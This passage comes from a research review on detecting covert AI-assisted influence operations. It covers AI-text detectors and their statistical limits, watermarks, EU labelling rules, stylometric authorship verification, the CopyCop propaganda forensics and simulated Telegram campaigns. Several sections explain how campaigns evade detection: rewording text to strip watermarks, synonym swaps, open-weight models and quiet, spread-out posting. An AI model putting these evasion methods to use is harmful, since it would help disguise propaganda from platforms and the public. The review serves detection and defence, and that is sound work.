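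The commercial products do very well on longer text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, and neither labelled any of them as AI. With a sample that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both had low false positive rates on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" for a whole essay counted as AI use, but much higher rates when the label "mixed" also counted.

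In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different results for 118 of 1,000 news articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labeled the article as AI and GPTZero labeled it as human.

Good results on essays and articles don't carry over to 30-word comments. Pangram's browser extension, which labels posts as a user scrolls, skips posts of 50 words or fewer. Skipping them is responsible, but an operator can avoid the check just by keeping every comment that short.

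Some people are also very good at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanized". These readers noticed words that chatbots favour, but also subtler features that software has trouble measuring.

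The readers in Dawkins and colleagues' study judged tweets and did far worse. The researchers recruited them from a crowdsourcing site without selecting for experience with chatbots. They were right 61% of the time about ordinary GPT-4o tweets and 54% about fine-tuned ones. They looked for formal language, correct grammar and too many emojis, which fine-tuning removes. The gap between the two studies probably comes from both the readers and the length of the texts. A platform could hire expert readers for a small number of long posts, but it would be rash to expect them to be nearly as accurate on single comments.

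### How many posts would be enough

The total variation distance, d, between human and machine texts limits how well any detector can perform. It is the largest gap that any rule could achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. If d is 0, the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, and if it is 1, a perfect rule exists. A detector with a false positive rate of x can therefore catch at most x + d of the machine texts. For example, if d is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 1%, it can catch at most 21%.

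The limit on AUC follows from this. Plot the catch rate against the false positive rate in a square with sides of length 1, and the AUC is the area under the curve. Since the curve can never rise above the line x + d, a triangle in the top left corner is out of reach. Its two short sides have length 1 − d, so its area is (1 − d)²/2, and

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2 = 1/2 + d − d²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves an upper limit on the AUROC of any detector. The limit depends on d, the total variation distance between the distributions of AI-written and human-written text. For d = 0.2 the limit is 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also estimates that d gets smaller as language models improve. An operator who fine-tunes a model on real posts is in effect reducing d.

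The limit is for one text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes the reply that with n independent texts from the same source, the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast. The distance for n texts is at least

1 − 2exp(−nd²/2)

With d = 0.2 and n = 150 texts, the exponent is −3 and the distance is at least 0.90. Some test could then have miss and false-alarm rates that add up to no more than 10%. A Moldovan recruit with 30 tasks a month would take five months to produce 150 texts.

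The test becomes much weaker if a recruit also writes posts unaided. When only a quarter of the posts are machine-written, d falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The number of posts needed depends on 1/d², so it rises sixteenfold, to about 2,400. If the recruit published 120 posts a month, 30 of them machine-written, collecting that many would take 20 months, too long to get a result before the election. An investigator who could guess which posts were paid work, such as everything about one referendum, could test only those and would again need 150 posts.

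In practice, fewer posts may be enough, because the formula gives only a guaranteed minimum. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged their classifier's scores over 20 tweets per account in the collection of AI-run accounts, the AUC rose to about 0.97, from 0.72 for single tweets. However, these accounts may have been unusually easy to catch, because the researchers who built the collection found them through tweets that revealed the accounts were AI-run. None of the accounts belonged to a real person who mixed a chatbot's text with their own.

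Another difficulty is that one person's posts are not independent, because they share that person's habits. If a woman writes her own posts in a stiff, predictable style, all 150 may look slightly machine-made, and pooling them strengthens the detector's wrong result. Comparing her recent posts with her older ones would avoid some of this error.

### Honest people who write with AI

Even a perfect detector would show only that AI had written a post, not that a hidden sponsor was behind it, because many people without one now use AI to write for them.

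The largest counts come from companies that sell detectors. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's browser extension flagged 18% of the posts its users scrolled past on five platforms from July to October 2026. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit. LinkedIn's share had been about 30% in March (Bloomberg, *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown*, 2026). Pangram's figures are a little lower. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that 13.8% of about a million posts longer than 50 words were AI-generated, with shares of 10% on X and 4.4% on Reddit. Among items longer than 250 words, the share was one in four.

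People who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds, and both companies benefit from alarming numbers. Academic estimates are more careful but cover different material. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for detector errors and estimated that about 24% of webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) found little AI text in most Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024, but up to 9% in a few communities in some months. In r/politics it never passed 1.3%. The study counted only very confident detections in comments of at least 250 tokens, so it probably missed a lot.

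*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a detector that separated human from machine text fairly well for Reddit posts but only partially for comments. The researchers did not turn its scores into a share of AI posts, because that would have meant assuming that their own generated samples resembled all the AI text on Reddit.

These shares limit how much AI writing can reveal about a recruit. Suppose that every recruit uses a chatbot for every post and that the detector never errs. Finding AI text then multiplies the odds that the account belongs to a recruit by 1 divided by the share of ordinary posts that are also AI-written. With Cui's figures, the most it can do is this:

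| Platform | Ordinary posts flagged as AI | Largest possible change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | × 2.4 |
| Facebook | 25% | × 4 |
| X | 13% | × 8 |
| Reddit | about 5% | × 20 |

On the imaginary platform used earlier, one in every 2,000 accounts belongs to a recruit, so multiplying the odds that an account belongs to a recruit by 8 still leaves about 250 innocent accounts for each recruit. These are best-case figures, since real recruits write some posts themselves and real detectors miss some AI-written posts.

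AI-written text is the strongest evidence of an influence operation where people rarely use AI. In Pangram's data, 98.1% of Reddit replies were human-written, so an AI-written reply there could raise the odds that an account is part of an operation by a factor of about 50. An operator would also want recruits to argue with strangers in replies. But most replies are too short for detectors to judge reliably, and ordinary users may start using AI there too, as they have on LinkedIn.

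Detectors also flag human writing that a chatbot has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which no chatbot could have written. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After a language model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%, though the ideas and most of the writing were still the researchers' own. The same can happen to someone who asks a chatbot to fix the spelling in their own complaint about a bus route, then posts it from their own account.

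### Writers whom detectors misjudge

Detectors flag some people who haven't used AI. In a 2023 test recounted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The wrongly flagged essays used more predictable words, and probability scores measure predictability. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays.

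Detectors differ enormously in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none as AI-written, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, RADAR flagged 88%, and the simplest probability scores flagged nearly all. The detectors ran at their standard settings, so badly placed thresholds may explain some of the worst rates. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the error is due to the writers being non-native speakers.

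Editing alone changes how often detectors mistake human writing for AI text. When a native-speaking editor corrected a set of manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose to 32%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%. The type of text also matters. In Janga and Zhan's test, a single log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged 13% of 50-token Wikipedia passages and under 1% of news passages of the same length.

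*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the one direct comparison on social media, ran an old OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other people's posts, a small gap. Some of the flagged posts may really have been AI-written.

These errors matter more in the search for influence operations than one would expect from the averages, because investigators pay particular attention to people posting about a country in a second language, such as emigrants and refugees. Detectors are more likely to flag these people's own writing as AI-generated, and they also have more reason than most to ask a chatbot for help with their grammar. An investigator who treated AI text as suspicious would therefore flag them more often, whether or not they had used a chatbot.

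### Watermarks after a light edit

A watermark avoids much of this bias because its false positive rate is calculated from the key and doesn't depend on who wrote the text. However, detection requires enough tokens, and the watermark has to survive any changes the recruit makes to the post.

Suppose half the tokens in unwatermarked text are green by chance, and the watermarked model makes 65% of its tokens green. To keep false positives below 1%, a detector must flag only posts with at least 28 green tokens out of 40, or 117 out of 200. It would catch about 31% of the watermarked 40-token posts and 98% of the 200-token ones.

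If the recruit changes one token in five, scattered through the text, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the tokens still carry the pattern, because each token's colour also depends on the token before it. The expected green share then drops from 65% to about 60%. The detector would still catch about 65% of the long posts but only 12% of the short ones. A stronger watermark would let it catch more of both, but would lower the quality of the writing somewhat.

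A watermark often survives light editing in a long article but seldom in a comment. Rewording the whole post with a different chatbot would remove it at any length. An operator can also use an open-weight model with no watermark. Some disguises work on only some detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms was very effective against probability scores but barely affected trained classifiers.

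### European rules on marking AI text

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains two duties that might seem to cover recruits. One requires the companies that make the models to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible, unless the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. This duty would normally apply to a chatbot that writes a post from a prompt, but not to one that corrects a user's spelling. The law doesn't require the person who posts the text to keep the mark intact.

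Under the other duty, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. This does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a volunteer who pastes in a campaign's AI-written paragraph is probably exempt. A paid recruit might count as a professional user, but could claim the exception for reviewed text by reading the post before publishing it and taking responsibility for it under their own name.

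Platforms can set stricter rules of their own. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 27 of 40 social media platforms had explicit rules on AI-generated content. To enforce a labelling rule on short text posts, a platform would need either users who disclose AI use honestly or a detector that works on posts as short as 30 words.

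## Comparing writing style across accounts and over time

Comparing a person's posts with their own older ones could distinguish someone who has drafted posts with a chatbot for years from someone who started last week because an operator pays them. Only the second person's writing has changed, but even a perfect AI-text detector would give the same result for both. The comparison would also reveal a human ghostwriter, whom an AI-text detector would miss. Investigators can also compare accounts with one another, to see whether people who used to write differently now write as if their posts came from one source.

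Linguists call a person's habitual way of writing an idiolect. Authorship verification, the task of judging whether two texts have the same author, is much older than chatbots. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a cruise and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell his writing from hers because the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

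Researchers have tested authorship verification mostly on real people's ordinary writing, with no operator directing them and no personhood check.

### From old posts to a distance

A typical comparison has five steps:

1. Collect a baseline of the holder's older posts. For Twitter users, Zeng and Nini took 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of disputed writing per person.
2. Hide the subject matter, or a switch from dogs to politics will look like a switch of writer. For some of their methods, Zeng and Nini replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels and kept punctuation and small words such as "of" and "but".
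3. Turn both sets of posts into numbers. A program can count chosen habits, or a model can produce a style vector, a list of numbers that it has learned to make similar for texts by the same author, whatever the topic. LUAR is a widely used model of this kind.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of numbers.
5. Compare the distance with a threshold, which researchers set using texts whose authors they know.

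A woman we'll call Vera wrote about her dogs for six years and then began posting tidy paragraphs about a referendum. An investigator pools 20 of her referendum posts, because a single post has too few sentences to measure, and counts five writing habits. The fourth column gives each habit's standard deviation among the platform's users, and the last column gives Vera's change divided by that standard deviation.

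| Habit | Old posts | Referendum posts | Spread among users | Change in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 7 | 16 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Sentences starting with a capital | 10% | 100% | 30 points | 3.0 |
| Commas per 100 words | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 words | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| "But" per 1,000 words | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 |

The distance is the average of the last column, 1.85. Suppose only 5% of accounts with a single known writer ever move more than 1.2 from their baseline. With a threshold of 1.2, the program would flag Vera.

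Forensic examiners prefer a likelihood ratio to a yes-or-no answer. If distances near 1.85 turn up in 20% of comparisons between two people but only 2% of comparisons within one person's writing, Vera's result is ten times as likely if somebody else wrote the referendum posts as if she did. The other writer could be a curator, a chatbot or her daughter who studies law.

The investigator can learn more by measuring the dog posts from the same months. If they are only 0.4 from the baseline, Vera still writes as she used to, except about the referendum. If the dog posts have changed too, she may have sold or rented out the account, or started using a chatbot for everything. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, a program that searches a user's timeline for sudden shifts of style as a sign that someone has sold or automated the account.

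### Short posts and ageing baselines

In *GerAV*, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) built a test from more than 400,000 pairs of German posts on Twitter and Reddit. The tweets averaged 34 words, and half the pairs had a single author. A language model they fine-tuned for the task reached an F1 of 0.82 on tweets. If its mistakes are evenly spread, it is wrong about 18% of the time, so a verdict of "different author" multiplies the odds that the authors differ by about 4.6. On the imaginary platform where one account in 2,000 belongs to a recruit, the model would flag more than 400 innocent accounts for each recruit it caught.

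Accuracy rises with text length, as it does for AI-text detectors. The simpler methods in the test went from an F1 of about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1.0 at 900. Scores averaged 0.06 lower on pairs from different topics than on pairs from the same topic, which suggests that the programs partly recognise what people write about. The usual threshold gives missed authors and false alarms equal weight, but anyone looking for rare recruits needs far fewer false alarms and would have to accept more misses.

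Old posts make a worse baseline than recent ones. In *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues tested authorship verification on forum posts, reviews and stories from a German fan-fiction site that went back 21 years. The F1 score was 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. They conclude that, without further changes to the models, verification is reliable only over fairly short periods.

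Most people also have more than one style at a time. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) modelled 40,000 people who wrote Reddit comments, emails, Wikipedia text or novels. A single style was the best fit for only 21%, while 61% had two to four styles and 18% had five or more. Reddit users who posted in many communities were much harder to recognise than those who kept to a few. Recognition also fell sharply within 24 months, as people moved to a new style that was as consistent as the old one.

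These findings weaken the case against Vera. Six years of dog posts don't show how she used to argue about politics. Any older posts in which she complained about the council or quarrelled with a neighbour would be a better baseline. Investigators can still use replies as evidence, because Yadav and colleagues found that people in email discussions did not drift towards the style of the person they were answering.

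### What a chatbot leaves of a writer

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much of a person's style survives AI editing. They trained programs to recognise 50 bloggers and 20 employees of the energy company Enron, then had a small open-weight model rewrite messages that the programs had not seen. LUAR, one of the programs, identified the right blogger for 81.5% of the original posts but only 15% of those the model had rewritten for clarity and professionalism. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini or Google's Gemini Flash had a similar effect, while an ordinary grammar corrector lowered LUAR's accuracy by only about 15 points.

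Pooling messages helped far less than one would expect. LUAR identified all 20 bloggers from eight original posts each, but only about half of them from rewritten posts, no matter how many it was given. The tests were small, with 200 blog posts and 80 emails averaging 190 words, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

A recruit who uses a chatbot to reword the operator's text would stop sounding like themselves, and a style comparison would probably detect the change. It would be just as likely to flag someone who had a chatbot polish their own opinions.

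An operator who rents an account has the opposite need, because the posts should still sound like the account holder. Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could imitate particular people's emails, text messages and tweets from samples of their writing, and scored the results with six authorship verification methods. Most scores indicated a different author, and the methods rejected the imitation tweets most firmly. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the people's own writing, because real people repeat themselves. Two of the methods rejected imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, so they may partly be recognising AI text. The test covered only one model, working from instructions and samples. A model trained further on a person's writing might do better.

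*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) tested whether text tuned to fool detectors keeps a style of its own. The study used Reddit comments from several models, some of them optimised against the detector Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing, while the AUC of StyleDetect, which compares style vectors, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. StyleDetect had the advantage of 100 sample texts from the original model, but a detector that compared the meaning of texts had the same samples and reached only 0.66.

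They also found an exception in text that a specially trained system had rewritten in a specific person's style. It got past every detector they tried when the detector had only one document to judge. Five documents were enough to detect it in blog posts, but rewritten Reddit comments stayed hard to detect up to about 50. A Moldovan recruit would produce 50 paid posts in under two months, but, as with AI-text detectors, the investigator would have to know which posts to pool. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that platforms already hold users' full posting histories, though outside researchers may not have them.

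### Accounts that change together

A change in one person's writing style is weak evidence, but simultaneous changes across many accounts can be strong evidence. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) describes COMPA, a system for finding hijacked accounts. COMPA profiled each account's normal behavior and grouped similar new messages. It flagged the accounts behind a group only if a large share of the group's messages departed from their senders' usual behavior. It detected 383,613 compromised accounts on Twitter and 11,087 on Facebook. A campaign that used AI to reword its messages would probably defeat grouping by similarity, but investigators could group posts by topic instead.

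Suppose 3% of a country's users markedly change their writing style in any given month. If 200 accounts start posting about a port contract in one month, about six of them should show such a change. If 80 do, chance is not a plausible explanation. But a phone maker might have added a rewriting button to its keyboard that month, so the investigator should also check 200 accounts that started posting about something else.

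It is harder to show that the accounts have one source. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) links AI writing help to more uniform style on Reddit and in academic papers, so strangers who use chatbots will come to write more alike. Software can sometimes identify the kind of chatbot. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work that distinguishes the GPT, Claude and Gemini families by word choice alone, even after rewriting or translation. But millions of people use each family, so finding that 200 accounts share one is weak evidence of a common source. Better evidence would be a shared feature that the chatbot doesn't give its other users, such as the same wrong date for a treaty or the same odd order of arguments.

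### Working back to the operator's instructions

Analysts can sometimes infer from text what the operator asked for. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) used only published articles to try to reconstruct how Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, produced them. Storm-1516 spreads stories through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. The case involves AI-written text and covert direction but no real account holders.

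Researchers compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites, published between December 2024 and December 2025, with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 sources belonging to the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

The best evidence was leftovers from the model's instructions, which were accidentally published in at least one article on 50 of the 84 sites. They included 115 comments about the task, 81 statements of a role, such as an expert with 30 years' experience, and 42 stray pieces of English. One article ended with a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked its own compliance. The instructions were to rewrite a source article in French, leave out other media, condemn President Macron and Ukraine's leadership, and speak well of Putin.

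Icard and colleagues then checked whether the whole collection looked as if it had come from such instructions.

| Measure | Instruction it relates to | CopyCop | Mainstream press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | Rewrite the source article | 10% | 2.5% |
| Share of sentences with a quotation | Leave out other media | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Subjectivity score | Condemn named leaders | 0.54 | 0.48 |
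| Objectivity score | Condemn named leaders | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The pattern fits the checklist, but it would also fit a human propagandist. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections differ in authorship, purpose and type of source, so the scores can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Their last test asked which model had written the articles. It relies on the idea that a language model changes AI-written text less than human text when told to rewrite it. They had seven models rewrite both collections and scored each rewrite as

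similarity = 1 − (character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

Insikt Group, a team of threat researchers, had earlier named three versions of Meta's Llama 3 as the likely tools. All three changed the CopyCop articles less than the mainstream ones, as predicted. So did Mistral, which showed the largest gap, and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral, though neither had been suspected. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more. Icard and colleagues read this as support for Llama 3 and a hint that Mistral models were also involved, but not as proof that a particular model was used. That seems about right, or even generous, since a model might also make few changes to human-written text that is vague and has few quotations.

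The count of leaked instructions may also be inaccurate, because a single AI model did the searching and nobody checked its results against human judgments. The models in the rewriting test needed an average of 95.5 hours of graphics-processor time each.

These methods suit operations that publish long articles automatically, but little of this would carry over to recruits. The checklist stayed in the article apparently because nobody read it before it went online, whereas a recruit pasting a paragraph into Facebook would probably notice a stray checklist. A 30-word comment is also too short for a reliable rewriting score.

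### Innocent reasons for a new style

The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) advises examiners to treat AI involvement as a competing hypothesis, report their uncertainty and validate their methods on the kind of text they are examining. An investigator studying recruits' accounts has at least four competing hypotheses to consider.

Someone who starts a new job may pick up its vocabulary and write more carefully. The change should then begin around the start date and appear in posts on many subjects. A study could take people who announced a new job on LinkedIn and count how many a style detector flags. A job in a ministry's press office complicates this, because it is an ordinary career move and also one way operators gain recruits.

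Investigators should compare posts only within one language, because a change of language alters most of the habits they count. The detector may not transfer either, as the model that *GerAV* trained on German tweets dropped from 0.82 to 0.68 on English ones. A person who has just begun posting in a second language has no baseline in it, so investigators can't reach a verdict on those posts. If the person's posts in their first language continue unchanged, nothing suggests that somebody else has taken over.

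Writing assistants are the hardest explanation to rule out when a person's style changes. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that about 18% of the text in American consumers' financial complaints appeared to be AI-assisted by late 2024. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that non-native speakers and junior researchers were among those whose style shifted most as AI tools spread. An investigator could run Vera's old posts through the popular chatbots and see whether the results resemble her referendum posts. If they do, a chatbot is enough to explain the change, and style can't show whether an operator was also involved. Even a change in her arguments might come from the software. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people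 who revise their own essays make small changes in varied directions, while language models asked to edit them shift both the style and the argument.

Activists may also write alike because they read the same newsletters and repeat the same slogans. Researchers should therefore compare a suspect with the suspect's own circle, not with random users. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) took a similar approach when it tested whether models could recognise a user's tweets, drawing some of the comparison tweets from that user's social network. If Vera sounds no more like the campaign than her openly partisan friends do, her style is no reason to suspect her. This comparison still can't distinguish a volunteer who pastes from a tweet bank, as the BJP's supporters did in India, from a paid recruit.

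Researchers could test this on known recruits in Moldova. The reporters recorded when the curators gave each instruction, including the advice on 8 February 2025 to reword posts with ChatGPT. Researchers could check whether the recruits' style changed after that date, and whether it changed more than the style of Moldovan trade unionists, party volunteers and people who had recently moved abroad. The result would depend on how many of the recruits' posts still exist in archives.

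### Unmasking people who need to hide

The main objection to these tools is that they can identify anonymous writers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They gave an AI agent a description of each user with the identifying details removed. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

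In a separate test, their software matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and found 45.1% of the true pairs at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older method. The software used interests, work history and chance remarks as well as style, so disguising style alone would not protect anyone who mentions their town and employer. The rate would be lower for careful users, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. On the harder task of matching the same person's accounts across Reddit's film communities, the software found only 2.8% at the same precision.

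A person's posts may therefore link the separate pseudonyms that a personhood credential provides. An investigator could use such matching to connect a recruit's TikTok and Facebook accounts, and a government could use it on a dissident.

Lermen and colleagues defend their work as a warning that obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. They did not try to identify any truly pseudonymous users on Hacker News or Reddit, and they withheld the agent and its prompts. Researchers who build verification tools say the tools are valuable in criminal investigations and plagiarism cases, but urge caution. Yadav and colleagues oppose any high-stakes use without significant human oversight. Kiefer and colleagues write in *When Writing Style Drifts* that nobody should treat a result as definitive evidence, and the *GerAV* paper says that its models' fairness is not guaranteed. These warnings are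 sensible, but a police force that downloads the published code doesn't have to follow them.

Comparing writing style is easiest to defend when a platform compares an account only with its own past, because the platform doesn't learn the holder's name and needs no new data. Searching for the same writer across accounts or platforms lacks these advantages and should require much stronger grounds for suspicion. Even comparing an account with its own past can harm people at risk. Malik and Awan note that AI rewriting can benefit people who need anonymity, because it makes their writing harder to trace. A dissident who starts using a chatbot for that reason will show the same sudden change of style as someone recruited into an influence operation.

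## Experiments with operators who adapt

An adaptive operator changes methods in response to detection, as Moldova's curators did when they stopped handing out finished text. Researchers rarely get good data on such operators, because those who adapt well enough never appear on a platform's list of removed accounts. Several teams have therefore run their own campaigns, in copies of real data or on private platforms, where they know which accounts belong to the operation.

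These experiments use AI-written text and hidden direction but no recruits. In all of them, bots, invented channels or simulated users post for the operator, and none includes a personhood check.

### Invented channels among 195 real ones

The most careful test is *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), by the same researchers who scored Telegram channels and Reddit communities for repetitive messages. A Telegram channel is a feed that its owner broadcasts to subscribers. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Israel and Iran. They then added small groups of invented channels to the data.

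Each invented channel imitated the writing style of a real one. A language model wrote its posts, mixing ordinary ones about the day's news with others that pushed the campaign's story. The stories were fictional, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers posted nothing on Telegram. They designed 20 campaigns and generated each one three times with new text.

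Five detectors then compared every pair of channels. Each checked for one kind of similarity: identical text, shared links, posting at the same moments, shared words and phrases, or similar meaning. The meaning detector turns each post into a list of numbers and can match an English post with its Russian translation.

Large news channels cover the same events and are bound to publish many similar posts, so the researchers adjusted for volume:

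tie between two channels = matching posts / √(posts by the first × posts by the second)

Two news channels with 400 posts each and 40 matches between them have a tie of 40/400 = 0.1, while two small channels with 50 posts each and 20 matches have a tie of 20/50 = 0.4. Raw counts would make the news channels look twice as suspicious, and in early tests they ranked big ordinary channels above the campaign's channels. A channel's final score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

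The table shows AUCs for campaigns of ten channels. In the first five rows, each channel pushed the story four times a day. In the last two, each pushed it once a day, with vaguer claims.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Same moments | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text with a link, posted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
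| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posting spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, posting spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Quiet, reworded, spread out | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Quiet, each channel in its own voice, spread out | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Across all 20 campaigns, the identical-text detector scored perfectly on copied posts but only between 0.36 and 0.53 on reworded ones. It often did worse than guessing, probably because ordinary news channels sometimes publish the same sentence, such as an army statement, while the campaign's channels almost never did. The timing detector's score fell from 0.95–0.97 to 0.42–0.54 once the channels stopped posting together. The link detector scored perfectly when posts carried the campaign's link but was useless when they didn't.

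Matching on shared words held up better, because two versions of a story about the same invented charity both have to name it. It worked less well when the claims were vague or the campaign was small, with an AUC of 0.63 for a campaign of five channels.

### Loud and quiet campaigns

The meaning detector found every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half the channels posted in Russian. Its AUC was 1.00 each time, and at least 87% of its top-ranked channels belonged to the campaign.

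It did much worse on quiet campaigns. An AUC of 0.94 means that a typical campaign channel ranks below about 6% of the ordinary ones. Among 195 real channels, that is about 12, enough to fill the top ten. If an analyst had checked the ten highest-ranked channels, on average only one would have belonged to the reworded quiet campaign, and only 0.3 when each channel wrote in its own voice.

The perfect scores on loud campaigns may also be slightly inflated. One model wrote all the invented channels' ordinary posts from the same headlines, so these posts may have resembled one another more than real channels' posts do, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge. This resemblance can't explain the whole result, though, because the quiet campaigns had the same kind of ordinary posts and mostly went undetected.

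Moldova's recruits got about one task a day, which made them closer to the quiet campaigns than to the loud ones, but they had fewer ordinary posts to hide the paid ones among.

### Which ordinary channels the detector flagged

The meaning detector had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels, about 32 of them, to catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the quiet one with individual voices. At the same error rates, a platform with 500 recruits among 1,000,000 accounts would flag about 166,000 ordinary accounts to catch 400 recruits. For the loud campaigns, the detector flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels, which would be about 3,000 accounts on the same platform.

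The mistakes were very uneven.

| Ordinary channels | Wrongly flagged in the hardest campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative commentary on geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Aggregators repost the same public reports, and state-aligned outlets echo one another, so their posts look alike without any covert campaign. Which channels get flagged also depends on the detector and the news. During the first two weeks of the war with Iran, the detector based on shared words flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels, against 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The data include only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates mean little. Even so, a platform would have to measure the errors again for each detector and each crisis, because adjusting for one political group wouldn't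 fix the bias.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn against using any of these detectors without human review. Reviewers would help, but they also make mistakes, and a group that gets flagged ten times as often as another will get reviewed ten times as often.

### When AI also writes the background

A second test also simulated the ordinary channels. A language model played 100 of them, using their real posts from March to May as examples, while 20 official and state-media channels replayed their actual messages. The simulated channels read, forwarded and responded to one another hour by hour. Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added campaign channels that pushed the same stories as before.

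Every detector failed. The meaning detector had found the reworded campaign perfectly among real channels, but its AUC among simulated channels was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in the other. To catch 80% of the campaign, it had to flag more than half of the 120 ordinary channels.

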